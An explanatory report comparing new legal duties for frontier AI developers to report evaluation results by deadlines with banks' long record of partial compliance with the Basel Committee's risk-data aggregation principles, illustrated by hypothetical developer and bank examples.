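# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI evaluation results by fixed deadlines, and what bank supervision shows about compliance

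## What does it mean to aggregate and report AI evaluation results by a deadline?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and until recently they alone decided which results to share. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require them to report the results by set dates.

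Banks have had a comparable duty for longer. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, told the largest banks to be able to collect and report their risk data by January 2016. When the Committee assessed 31 of these banks in 2022, only two complied with all of its principles for doing this, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Under both duties, somebody has to find all the results and put them into one record before reporting them, a step that is easy to overlook.

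### Evaluations and who runs them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses models, systems and the organisations that operate them. This section uses the narrower sense because it concerns test results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use such skills harmfully.

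The methods differ a good deal in cost. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing body wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, describes four:

- automated question sets, which software can grade
- agent tasks, where the model works through a long job with tools
- red teaming, where specialists probe the model by hand
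- uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't

The institute needed a few days to run a light round of automated tests, or one to two weeks including the time to check and write up the results. Its deepest assessments took several weeks. So a law that allows two weeks for a new result will mostly produce results from light automated tests.

Developers run many evaluations themselves, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this because in-house researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside evaluators work on terms that the developer largely sets. OpenAI scored 25% for third-party replication in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) because it committed to outside testing only where it judged that a release warranted it, and then only "when available and feasible". Most outside evaluators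 have also had no access to developers' live internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran a pilot. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tension over publishing the findings has already begun.

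Governments test models too. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five developers with CAISI agreements.

Evaluation results end up in many places because many people produce them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) describes dangerous-capability tests that many in-house teams and outside evaluators conduct and review under intense time pressure. The model also keeps changing. The AI Security Institute saw grounds for a new test whenever a developer makes a major update, connects the model to a tool such as web search, or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and also when outsiders discover a new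 way of drawing out its abilities. Each score therefore applies to one version on one date, and a table that lists only "model A" omits the version and the date.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered roughly 102,000 published results from leaderboards, company documents and other sources, and found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard public test), only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another party's result. Because the study covered public benchmarks, it can't show whether the results of companies' confidential safety tests are in better or worse order.

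### Three duties

A law on evaluation results can demand three things, and a firm can do any one of them well while failing at the others.

Running a test produces a raw record of how many tasks a particular version of a model solved on a particular day. A duty to test does not specify where that record must go.

Aggregating means collecting results from many sources into one record that people can compare, sum or rank. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), whose collected results came in 31 different formats, sets out what each entry needs for this. An entry has to show who ran the test, where the result came from, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether a high score is good or bad. The individual answers can go in a separate file. Settings matter because a score depends on the harness (the software,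 tools and budget with which the model runs) and on elicitation (the effort that testers make to bring out the model's best performance). Deciding whether scores from different harnesses belong in one table is harder than recording these details, but even the records are often incomplete. In the collection of Reuel and colleagues, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one detail that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

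Reporting means passing the results, or a summary of them, to an authority or the public, and the content depends on the recipient. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that only governments should get details of how developers train their models, while safety results should also go to other developers and independent experts. McCaslin and colleagues would have developers give sensitive details to a third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement in place of the details. Under their checklist, developers would report the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active and the number of runs. The checklist deliberately assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a clear account of a poor test.

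### Three kinds of deadline

An implementation deadline is the date by which a firm must have a capability in place. The Basel Committee set one for January 2016, from which point banks were supposed to be able to aggregate their risk data whenever they had to. A firm doesn't have to submit anything to its supervisor on the date itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has missed the deadline.

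A recurring deadline falls at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. An authority that tracks due dates can easily tell when one has been missed, but a report submitted on time can still be poor.

An event-triggered deadline starts to run when an event occurs, such as a model release or a serious incident. A developer can postpone a release until the results are ready, but it cannot control when an incident happens.

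Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to combine periodic reviews of slow-changing things like governance, reviews triggered by releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Continuous monitoring has no deadline in the ordinary sense.

### An invented developer

Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, has two models, A and B, and three versions of each were in use between April and June. A hypothetical law requires it to report the results of four tests on every version in use that quarter by 15 July. Larkfield's security team tests cyber-attack skills on 50 tasks, and its agents team tests autonomous work on 40. A contractor asks each version 200 biology questions. A government institute sends 500 harmful requests and counts the refusals. With six versions and four tests, there should be 24 results.

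On 15 July 22 of them do. Here are five of the raw records:

| Where the record is | Name on the file | Test | Date | Settings on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team's log | A3 | Cyber | 18 June | 10 attempts per task | 22 of 50 solved |
| Agents team's spreadsheet | a3-final | Autonomy | 21 June | 1 attempt per task | 14 of 40 completed |
| Contractor's May file | A2 | Biology | 12 May | none | 128 of 200 correct |
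| Contractor's June file | A-preview | Biology | 20 June | none | 142 of 200 correct |
| Institute's letter | B2 | Safeguards | 2 June | safeguards on | 490 of 500 refused |

An employee copies everything into one table, which is the aggregated record:

| Version | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22% | 61% | 15% | 97% |
| A2 | 30% | 71% | 20% | 96% |
| A3 | 44% | – | 35% | – |
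| B1 | 12% | 48% | 5% | 98% |
| B2 | 18% | 52% | 10% | 98% |
| B3 | 26% | 57% | 10% | – |

Twenty entries are right, one is wrong and three are blank. The wrong entry is A2's biology score. The employee thought "A-preview" was a second run of A2, but it was A3, so they replaced A2's correct score of 64% with 71%. The same mistake left A3's biology score blank, although the contractor delivered it on time.

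The other blanks have different causes. The institute is still testing A3's safeguards and will deliver the results on 24 July, nine days late. Nobody ever arranged the safeguards test for B3. The table shows all three blanks as dashes, although one requires a search through the files, one a telephone call and one a new test. Batzner and colleagues designed their repository to handle such problems. Every run gets its own identifier, conflicting results stay side by side, contributors log corrections instead of overwriting old entries, and missing settings are marked as missing. Under those rules, Larkfield's table would still include both the 64% and the 71%, and somebody might have asked why they differed.

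Larkfield then sends its report, on time:

> Six versions are in use. The highest results were 44% for cyber (A3), 71% for biology (A2) and 35% for autonomy (A3). Every version tested refused at least 96% of harmful requests.

The biology figure repeats the table's mistake. The final sentence is true, but it is the more serious fault because a reader cannot tell that the institute had results for only four of the six versions, or that A3, the version with the strongest attack skills, is one of the two without a result. The table showed these blanks, and the writer left them out. The authority would need the table to catch this omission. To catch the biology mistake, it would also need the contractor's files and a record tracing the figure back to them, which banks call data lineage.

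If the law had set the deadline at A3's public release, Larkfield could have delayed the release until the institute's result came in. It cannot delay the end of a quarter, so an honest report on 15 July has to show that the result is missing and give the date when it will follow.

### Four grades of compliance

A firm complies fully when it can produce a complete and correct record of everything the duty covers, on the due date and on every later one. A firm can lose this status after reaching it. The Basel Committee (2023) wrote in its press release that all the banks, including the two that already complied fully, had more work to do "to attain or sustain full compliance".

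Partial adoption means that a firm meets only some of the requirements, or meets them for only some of its models. Larkfield, for example, has 20 correct entries out of 24, but that percentage overstates how close it is to full compliance because two of the four faulty entries belong to A3.

Reactive adoption is compliance work that starts only after an inspection, a crisis or a penalty, and covers mainly what that event exposed. Suppose the authority discovers the mix-up over "A-preview". Larkfield agrees on a naming rule with its contractor but does not change how it books tests at the institute, so another safeguards result is missing next quarter. A reactive firm will usually be a partial adopter as well.

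A firm complies only on paper when it has the policies, committees and completed forms but cannot produce the figures behind them. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could similarly devolve into a "checkbox exercise". An outsider who sees only the documents may be unable to tell such a firm from a fully compliant one. A supervisor can tell them apart with a fire drill, by asking without warning for, say, every A3 result by the next evening and checking what each firm sends.

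### Why banks are the comparison

The Basel principles are an unusual case of a duty about data, with a date attached and a long public record of what firms did afterwards. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) appeared nearly ten years after the principles and seven years after the date for compliance, and it followed several earlier assessments of the same kind. No AI reporting law has a history of that length. The comparison is useful for what it can show about firms that have to gather scattered data by a deadline, and it has to survive at least four differences:

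- There are far fewer firms. The Committee assessed 31 banks, while *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a field that depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. This ought to make supervision easier.
- The measurements are young. Banks mostly add up sums of money. The AI Security Institute thought the science of evaluation too new to certify a system as safe, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found no stable scientific consensus on the risks and how to manage them.
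- The models change fast. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, by the estimate of Brundage and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that evidence about risks emerges slowly while capabilities grow rapidly.
- Government testers are weak next to a bank supervisor, who examines a firm continuously and can order it to correct what is wrong. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, passed on reports in September that the British institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The American testing framework is voluntary, and the White House, which finalised it in August, had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither testing body enforces the new reporting laws, whose own authorities have penalties to draw on.

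## What did the Basel Committee require of banks, and by when?

A bank's exposure to a customer is the amount it could lose if that customer failed to pay. Large banks struggle to calculate this amount because they lend and trade through many subsidiaries, and several of their customers may belong to the same corporate group. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many banks could not produce the figure in time to act on it.

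The Senior Supervisors Group, which brings together supervisors from ten countries, documented the problem at a set of large firms in its *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014). Counterparties are the other parties to a bank's financial contracts. Without reliable figures on them, managers could not decide which risks to reduce, and supervisors could not see how far one firm's failure would hurt the others.

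In late 2008 the group started asking the largest firms for a daily list, due within two business days, of their 20 largest exposures to banks, their 20 largest to other financial companies and their 20 largest to companies outside finance. In April 2011 the group relaxed this to a weekly list due within three business days, partly so that firms could check their data more thoroughly. Even so, only 13 of the 19 firms met the easier standard in 2012. Two European banks sent their lists fortnightly and monthly instead of weekly.

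An industry body had written in August 2008 that a firm should be able to monitor such exposures within hours. Four years later, a third of these firms could not reliably do so within three days, although they knew exactly which list to prepare. The Senior Supervisors Group worried even more about accuracy. Firms had become faster and their lists more complete, but many still compiled the figures by hand and made mistakes.

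### What the Principles ask of banks

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) came out of this experience. Bankers call the document BCBS 239. Of its 14 principles, 11 are for banks and three are for their supervisors. It deals mainly with reports to a bank's own board and senior managers. The Committee said that banks "may also benefit" from treating their reports to supervisors in the same way, but it did not require this.

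Principles 1 and 2 cover governance and infrastructure. The board and senior management have to approve the bank's arrangements for risk data, provide enough money and staff, and know what the reports leave out, such as data that a subsidiary cannot legally send abroad. People with IT and data expertise have to check independently that the arrangements work. Before a large acquisition, the board has to consider how the other company's data would affect the bank's own.

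The systems must work in a crisis as well as in normal times. A bank must use single identifiers or common naming rules for customers, counterparties and accounts across the whole group. It may keep several data models if it has reliable automated procedures to reconcile them.

Maintaining common names for data takes continuing work. *Ontology drift is a challenge for explainable data governance* (Chen, 2021) tracked a standard vocabulary of financial concepts that the industry updates every quarter. In the first quarter of 2020, its editors removed 880 concepts and added 173, changes together equal to 34% of the new list. Banks don't have to use this vocabulary, so the figure doesn't measure the state of their own records. But a bank that had matched its data to the old list would have had to redo a lot of the matching.

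Principles 3 to 6 deal with aggregation:

- **Accuracy (3).** A bank should combine its data by largely automated means, control them as strictly as its accounts, and reconcile them with their sources. It may use spreadsheets if it has effective controls over them.
- **Completeness (4).** The data must cover all material risks across the group, including promises that don't appear on the balance sheet, such as guarantees. Managers should be able to break the figures down by subsidiary, industry or region. The bank doesn't have to express every kind of risk in the same unit.
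- **Timeliness (5).** The bank must produce up-to-date figures quickly enough for the risk in question, and faster in a crisis. The Committee named several risks that need this speed, and a bank's total exposure to a large corporate borrower is the first on the list.
- **Adaptability (6).** The bank must be able to answer questions that nobody planned for. If a manager or supervisor supplies a list of countries and a date, for example, it should quickly be able to add up its lending to those countries on that date.

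Principles 7 to 11 concern the reports. Staff have to reconcile each report with the underlying data and explain any errors they find (7). The reports should cover every material risk and include forecasts (8). They should be clear to their readers, and a board usually needs fewer figures and more interpretation than a specialist does (9). The board and senior managers decide how often they need each report, and the bank regularly tests whether it can deliver on time, particularly under stress (10). The reports have to reach the right people and stay confidential (11).

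### What supervisors have to do

Under Principle 12, supervisors should periodically review banks' compliance. The Basel Committee suggested that supervisors occasionally request data on a chosen risk at short notice, which is the fire drill described earlier.

Under Principle 13, supervisors need the means to make a bank correct its weaknesses, and should set a timetable when they order corrections. They can examine the bank more intensively, demand an outside review, or make it hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Where poor data seriously weaken a bank's control of its risks, supervisors should also be able to limit those risks or the growth of its business. Under Principle 14, supervisors in different countries should share what they find about an international bank and avoid examining the same thing twice.

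### Terms left to judgement

The Committee did not define many of these requirements numerically. For example, it did not say what share of a process must run without manual work to count as "largely automated", or how many hours a bank may take to produce a "timely" report. Each bank sets its own reporting requirements, which must satisfy its supervisor.

Under the Basel Committee's fuller test for "material", a bank may leave information out only in exceptional cases, and only if the omission would not change a decision. A small exposure can therefore be material, for instance if it is growing quickly. The bank must be able to explain any omission.

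Experts may occasionally fill gaps in the data with their own judgement, but they must document their reasoning so that somebody else can review it. A bank may also trade one principle against another in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about an unfamiliar risk. The people who use the figures must then know the figures' limitations, and the trade-off must not materially affect decisions about risk.

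This flexibility makes sense for banks with very different businesses, but it makes compliance harder to establish. A bank and its supervisor can disagree about whether a reporting process is good enough even when they agree on all the facts.

### One borrower, three subsidiaries

Suppose a hypothetical bank, Tarn, does business with a shipping company, Orvel, through subsidiaries in Frankfurt, New York and Singapore. One euro is worth $1.10, and Orvel has pledged no assets as security. Tarn has four records:

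| Subsidiary | System | Customer on the record | Amount | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Loans | Orvel, no. 4471 | €300m | €300m |
| New York | Loans | Orvel, no. 4471 | $220m | €200m |
| New York | Derivatives | Orvel Chartering, no number | $110m | €100m |
| Singapore | Guarantees | Orvel, no. 4471 | $110m | €100m |

The derivatives are contracts whose value moves with fuel prices, and the table shows what Orvel would owe if they ended today. The guarantee is Tarn's promise to pay Orvel's suppliers if Orvel doesn't. The correct total is:

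€300m + €200m + €100m + €100m = €700m

Tarn allows itself at most €650m with any one borrower, so it is €50m over its limit.

Orvel owns Orvel Chartering, but the derivatives record doesn't include customer number 4471, so software that adds up every record with that number misses €100m and gives a total of €600m. Tarn therefore appears to have room to lend Orvel another €50m.

A duplicate record, by contrast, makes the total too high. Suppose the Frankfurt office arranged the Singapore guarantee and kept its own copy under a different reference number. The software would count the guarantee twice, and the total would be €800m if the derivatives record were correct.

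If Tarn makes both mistakes, they cancel out and the total is still the correct €700m, so checking only the total would not reveal them. But the figure includes a guarantee that doesn't exist and leaves out the derivatives. If fuel prices move overnight and the derivatives exposure rises to $165m, or €150m, the true total becomes €750m while Tarn's report still shows €700m. A bank therefore needs to check individual records as well as totals.

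Now suppose Tarn has removed the duplicate but not yet found the missing number, and one morning rumours spread that Orvel cannot pay its debts. The derivatives exposure is still €100m. The software can produce the €600m figure within an hour, but staff would need two days to compare names across all the systems and reach €700m.

If Tarn's risk managers report €600m to the board without comment, the figure will be €100m too low and will wrongly put the bank under its limit. That error is plainly material because it could change the board's decision. But if they wait two days for the correct figure, the board may act too late. They could instead report that afternoon that matched records total €600m, and that New York has another €150m of derivatives with shipping companies that nobody has yet checked for links to Orvel. The board would then know that the total is between €600m and €750m,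 and could stop new lending while staff finish checking.

Tarn can reasonably answer with a range this time, but not indefinitely. The Committee lists exposure to a large corporate borrower among the risks that need fast figures, so Tarn can't reasonably say the request was unfamiliar. If it still needs two days next time, it has a problem meeting Principle 5.

### The dates

In November 2011, before the Principles existed, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, recommended that such expectations be written and that the most important banks meet them by the beginning of 2016. It chose that date because an extra capital requirement for the same banks would start to take effect then. The Basel Committee kept the date when it published the Principles on 9 January 2013, so banks had three years from the final text.

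The Basel Committee set different dates for different banks:

- Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world financial system, had until January 2016 if the Financial Stability Board had put them on its list in November 2011 or November 2012.
- Banks that joined the list later have three years from the day they join. A bank added in November 2015, for example, had until November 2018.
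- For banks that matter mainly to one country's financial system, the Committee "strongly suggested" that national supervisors apply the Principles three years after giving them that status.

The Committee expected the first group of banks to start making progress in early 2013 rather than wait until 2016. Supervisors were likely to ask these banks in early 2013 to assess themselves against the Principles. The banks and their supervisors would then agree on timetables for closing the gaps. The Committee planned to follow their progress and share its findings with the Financial Stability Board at least once a year.

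It also allowed some flexibility on the deadline in "very specific and exceptional circumstances". Its example was a bank that had outsourced some of its data processing under a contract running beyond 2016.

### Whether the Principles are binding

The Basel Committee wrote that the first group of banks "must" meet the Principles by January 2016, but it has no legal power over any bank. Its standards take effect through national authorities, which can write them into their own rules or use them when they examine banks. The Committee lists the Principles among its guidelines.

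Some countries never wrote the Principles into their rules. In a footnote to its 2023 progress report, the Basel Committee explained that it uses the word "compliance" even though not all jurisdictions require banks to comply. All of the jurisdictions do support the Principles. So the 29 banks that did not comply fully in 2022 had fallen short of an international standard, but had not necessarily broken a law.

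The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, treats the Principles as a benchmark of best practice. A European Union directive on bank capital, which member states have put into national law, requires banks to have sound arrangements for identifying, managing and reporting their risks. If a euro-area bank cannot add up its exposures, the ECB can rely on that law without having to show that the Principles are binding.

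### From principles to seven expectations

By 2024 the ECB had concluded that banks' progress was generally insufficient, and it explained in more detail what it wanted. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), published in May, sets out seven expectations for the banks it supervises directly, including many that are not G-SIBs. It doesn't replace the Principles, and banks have to read the two together. The main differences are:

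| Subject | 2013 Principles | 2024 Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the arrangements and provides resources | Also makes one or two of its executive members responsible for carrying them out |
| Scope | Risk data and key risk models | Adds published financial reports and reports to supervisors |
| Roles | Data owners and independent checks | Adds a central data governance office and periodic reviews by internal auditors |
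| Data architecture | A dictionary of terms, with single identifiers or common names | Adds complete data lineage for key risk indicators |
| Data quality | Banks measure accuracy and correct poor data | Adds a register of faults with their causes, effects and repair deadlines |
| Timeliness | Fast enough for the risk in question | No more than 20 working days for a monthly or quarterly risk report |
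| Implementation | A strategy, with timetables agreed with supervisors | Adds milestones, assigned responsibilities and temporary fixes for slow repairs |

The Guide states that it imposes no new requirements. During the 2023 consultation on the draft, the European Banking Federation, which represents banks across Europe, objected that the Committee's "may" on including financial and supervisory reports seemed to have become a "must". In its published replies, the ECB confirmed that it expected banks to include these reports and said it had told them so in a 2019 letter. The expectation was therefore not new in 2024, but it goes further than the Committee's 2013 text. The ECB also warned banks not to treat the Guide as a chance to "reset the clock" on work they should already have done.

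The 20-day mark is the most concrete change. In a review of 25 banks that began in 2016, the ECB had found that many monthly risk reports took 40 working days or more to produce. At that speed, the board would see January's risks near the end of March, instead of around the end of February if the report took 20 working days. The ECB reasoned that a bank whose report takes more than 20 working days cannot react to changes in time, and it expects much faster reporting where risks are large or volatile.

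Several banking associations called the limit unsuitable and unachievable for all regular reports. They argued that a thorough report takes time, and that managers could rely on short "flash" reports in the meantime. This is a reasonable way to handle the trade-off that Tarn faced, provided the early figures are roughly right. The ECB did not rule out flash reports, but said banks must regularly compare them with the final figures and act on any large differences. It was also concerned that managers base their decisions on other sources when the main report comes too late.

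UniCredit, an Italian bank, asked the ECB to apply the 20-day deadline to the data rather than the finished report, since a report may have to wait several days for a committee to meet. The ECB refused because it thought risk reports should go out regardless of when committees meet.

The limit applies only in normal times, and the Guide sets no numerical limit for a crisis. The ECB also declined to list the figures that banks would need more quickly in a crisis. It left each bank to define what counts as a crisis and what it must report during one, and referred banks to the examples in the 2013 Principles.

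## How many banks met the requirements?

The Basel Committee published seven reports between December 2013 and November 2023 on how well the largest banks follow the Principles. No more than three banks complied with all of them at any assessment, and two of 31 did in June 2022. But supervisors thought most of the others had only minor work left, so the record looks much better if one counts banks that nearly complied.

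### The rating scale

A bank gets a separate rating for each of the 11 Principles that apply to banks:

- **4, fully compliant:** the bank achieves the Principle's aim with the systems and processes it already has
- **3, largely compliant:** only minor work remains
- **2, materially non-compliant:** significant work remains
- **1:** the bank has not adopted the Principle

Only a bank rated 4 on all 11 Principles counts as fully compliant. A bank with ten 4s and one 3 is excluded, as are banks with years of work left. One bank went from full compliance with none of the Principles in 2016 to full compliance with four in 2017, but this did not affect the headline figure.

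The ratings depend heavily on judgement, because the Basel Committee deliberately set no numerical benchmarks for them. Seven supervisory authorities filled in the survey for the Committee's June 2018 report, so two banks with equally good data could have received different ratings from different supervisors.

### The seven reports

| Published | Position assessed | Who rated the banks | Banks | Result |
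|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2013 | The banks | 30 | 10 expected to miss the January 2016 deadline |
| January 2015 | 2014 | The banks | 31 | 14 expected to miss it |
| December 2015 | 2015 | The banks | Not announced | "Some" expected to miss it |
| March 2017 | 2016 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 fully compliant |
| June 2018 | 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 fully compliant |
| April 2020 | End of 2018 | Supervisors | 34 | None fully compliant |
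| November 2023 | June 2022 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 fully compliant |

The fall from three banks to none is correct, though it looks like a mistake. The Basel Committee gave both figures and contrasted them in its April 2020 report.

Sources give two dates for the assessment that found no compliant banks. Supervisors rated the banks in 2019, based on their position at the end of 2018, and the results came out in April 2020. The Basel Committee (2020) used the 2018 date in its press release, as did the trade-press article *Banks stride towards BCBS 239 implementation*. In its 2023 report, the Committee called the same exercise the 2019 assessment, so readers could mistake it for two assessments and count it twice.

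The Committee's wording also makes it hard to tell who rated the banks. When the Basel Committee (2018) announced the results for 2017, it described "a self-assessment survey completed by authorities with supervisory responsibility". Despite the term "self-assessment", the authorities were rating the banks. Banks rated themselves only in the first three reports. The authorities took over just after the January 2016 deadline, so results from before and after it are hard to compare.

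The sample sizes also differ slightly between reports. The Basel Committee's 2023 report compared 31 banks in 2022 with 30 in 2019 and 29 in 2017, but the original reports covered 34 banks for 2019 and 30 for 2017. The Committee attributed the differences between years to newly designated G-SIBs, which doesn't explain why the two older totals shrank. This hardly affects the headline result, since three banks are about a tenth of either 29 or 30.

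A few banks in the later samples also had more time because they had joined the G-SIB list recently. The 34 banks in the April 2020 report included at least one that had joined in 2018 or 2019, so its deadline had not passed by the end of 2018. But very few of the 34 had this extra time, and most of the others were due to comply in January 2016.

### Forecasts that kept slipping

The early self-assessments are most useful as a record of what banks expected. In December 2013, the Basel Committee reported that 10 of 30 banks did not think they could comply fully by the deadline. A year later, the number had risen to 14 of 31, according to the Committee's *Second progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015).

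The other banks' confidence was hard to reconcile with their own ratings. The Basel Committee published detailed answers from the 30 banks that took part in both years. In 2014 none of them gave itself a 4 for its IT infrastructure (Principle 2) or for the accuracy of its data (Principle 3), so none claimed full compliance. Yet 16 planned to reach it by January 2016. Of the 15 banks that rated themselves materially non-compliant on accuracy, 10 still expected to be ready in time. All 20 banks that expected to meet Principle 2 by the deadline gave December 2015 or January 2016 as their date, which left no room for delays. The Committee worried that such dates were too ambitious.

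It was right to worry, because only one bank complied in full by the deadline, as the Basel Committee reported in March 2017. Supervisors now made forecasts of their own. According to Investment Executive, a financial newspaper, they expected a second bank to comply shortly, 24 more by the end of 2018 and the last four later than that. These forecasts turned out no better than the banks' had:

| Forecast | Banks expected to comply fully | Banks that did |
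|---|---|---|
| Made by banks in 2014 | 16 by January 2016 | 1 |
| Made in the 2016 assessment | 11 by the end of 2017 | 3 |
| Made in the 2016 assessment | 26 by the end of 2018 | 0 |
| Made in the 2019 assessment | 29 by the end of 2021 | 2 (in June 2022) |

The last row is less exact than the others. The Committee headed its table "Expected date of full compliance", but wrote in the text that most banks expected to implement the Principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020, so some of the 29 may have meant the weaker goal. The sample had also changed by 2022. But neither point can explain a gap as wide as the one between 29 and two.

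For most of a decade, most banks were expected to comply fully within a year or two. Supervisors had seen the banks' plans and could ask about them, but their forecasts were still far too optimistic. I would therefore put little weight on any forecast of full compliance unless the bank has already shown that it can produce the figures.

### Averages rose while full compliance fell

Average ratings give a fuller picture than the count of perfect scores. The figures for 2014 are the banks' own, and those for 2016 and 2017 come from their supervisors:

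| Principle | Banks, 2014 | Supervisors, 2016 | Supervisors, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| 2. Infrastructure | 2.43 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| 3. Accuracy of data | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4. Completeness | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| 5. Timeliness | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| 6. Adaptability | 2.60 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | 2.67 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| 8. Comprehensiveness of reports | 3.27 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
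| 9. Clarity | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| 10. Frequency | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 11. Distribution | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Average of all 11 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 2.91 |

Banks did best at sending reports to the right people and worst at the systems and data behind those reports. In 2014, seven banks gave themselves a 4 for comprehensive reports but only a 3 for complete data, which is odd, because a report can't cover more than the data it draws on.

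Average ratings changed very little from 2016 to 2017. The largest change was 0.13, equivalent to four of the 30 banks moving up one grade. Averages on four Principles fell slightly. The Basel Committee called most banks' progress "at best, marginal", but added that large IT projects take years and that improvements may not show in the ratings immediately.

By the next assessment, the averages had risen on all 11 Principles, and no bank was rated 1 on any of them. Nine banks were still materially non-compliant on infrastructure, and the number of fully compliant banks had fallen from three to none. The Basel Committee attributed the downgrades partly to closer analysis and partly to the wider scope of banks' projects. This is plausible, because it would be strange for the best banks to lose ability while the group as a whole improved. More likely, at least some of the three had received a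 4 for a narrower task than supervisors had in mind by 2019.

### What changed between 2019 and 2022

In 2022 most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the Principles, but there was no Principle with which all 31 fully complied. Ratings were generally higher than in 2017. The comparison with 2019 is less encouraging:

| Change since 2019 | Principles |
|---|---|
| More banks fully compliant | Governance (1), infrastructure (2) |
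| Average roughly unchanged | Completeness (4), adaptability (6), clarity (9) |
| Average lower | Governance (1), timeliness (5), accuracy of reports (7) |
| Fewer banks fully compliant | Timeliness (5), adaptability (6), accuracy of reports (7) |

Governance appears twice because banks' scores diverged. A larger share had a 4, but more banks than before had a 2, and one had dropped to a 1. Some banks evidently had trouble getting governance right and keeping it right, though one might have expected it to be the easiest part because a bank's board can approve a policy fairly quickly.

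The declines in timeliness, adaptability and accurate reporting matter more, because a bank needs these abilities in a crisis. Between the two assessments, banks faced the Covid-19 pandemic, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Regulators asked for detailed figures at short notice and more often than usual. Some banks had trouble adapting and went back to compiling reports by hand, which the Basel Committee doubted they could keep doing through a long period of stress.

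### Whether the banks got worse

A bank's rating can fall because its data have deteriorated or because its supervisor has looked more carefully. Some supervisors told the Committee in 2017 that what they found on site could differ surprisingly from what banks had told them in off-site reviews. Suppose a supervisor gives a bank a 3 after reading its policies, then lowers the rating to 2 when inspectors discover that two subsidiaries use different codes for the same customers. The rating has dropped even though the codes were just as inconsistent the year before. The Committee suggested that more intrusive supervision and what supervisors learned from the pandemic might explain some of the changes by 2022.

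The requirements also became harder to meet. Banks bought other companies, entered new businesses and extended their projects to financial and supervisory reports, and some supervisors refined what they expected as they gained experience. A bank could therefore lose its rating of 4 without getting worse, or improve and only keep its old rating.

Outsiders can't separate these effects because the Committee doesn't name the banks it reports ratings for. The reports don't show whether the two banks rated compliant in 2022 were among the three in 2017. One supervisor also revised its 2016 ratings after the Committee published them. Small changes from one assessment to the next are therefore weak evidence about whether banks improved. The evidence that few banks fully complied is much stronger, because supervisors found this in four assessments, with different samples and increasingly thorough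 inspections.

The number of compliant banks may partly reflect a standard that keeps rising, which arguably makes full compliance almost impossible. But the Committee had always meant the Principles to apply to a bank as it currently is, including whatever it has recently bought. A board in 2022 would have little use for a system that could add up the bank's exposures from 2013 but not its current ones.

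### How banks saw themselves

In 2022, banks tended to rate their own compliance higher than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds of assessment while still running multi-year projects to fix widespread faults in their data. Most of these banks read the Principles narrowly and treated the faults as a separate, broader problem. They may not have been dishonest, but a supervisor who relied on their answers would have badly overestimated their compliance.

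The Committee described this gap but gave no figure for it, and the earlier ratings don't supply one. The averages rose slightly, from 2.85 in 2014, when banks rated themselves, to 2.89 when supervisors took over. If banks had inflated their ratings, one might expect a fall. The only clear drop was in the rating for comprehensiveness of reports, from 3.27 to 3.00. But banks had two years to improve between the two sets of ratings, and real improvement could have hidden the effect of stricter rating. Measuring the gap properly would require a self-rating and a supervisor's rating for the same bank on the same date.

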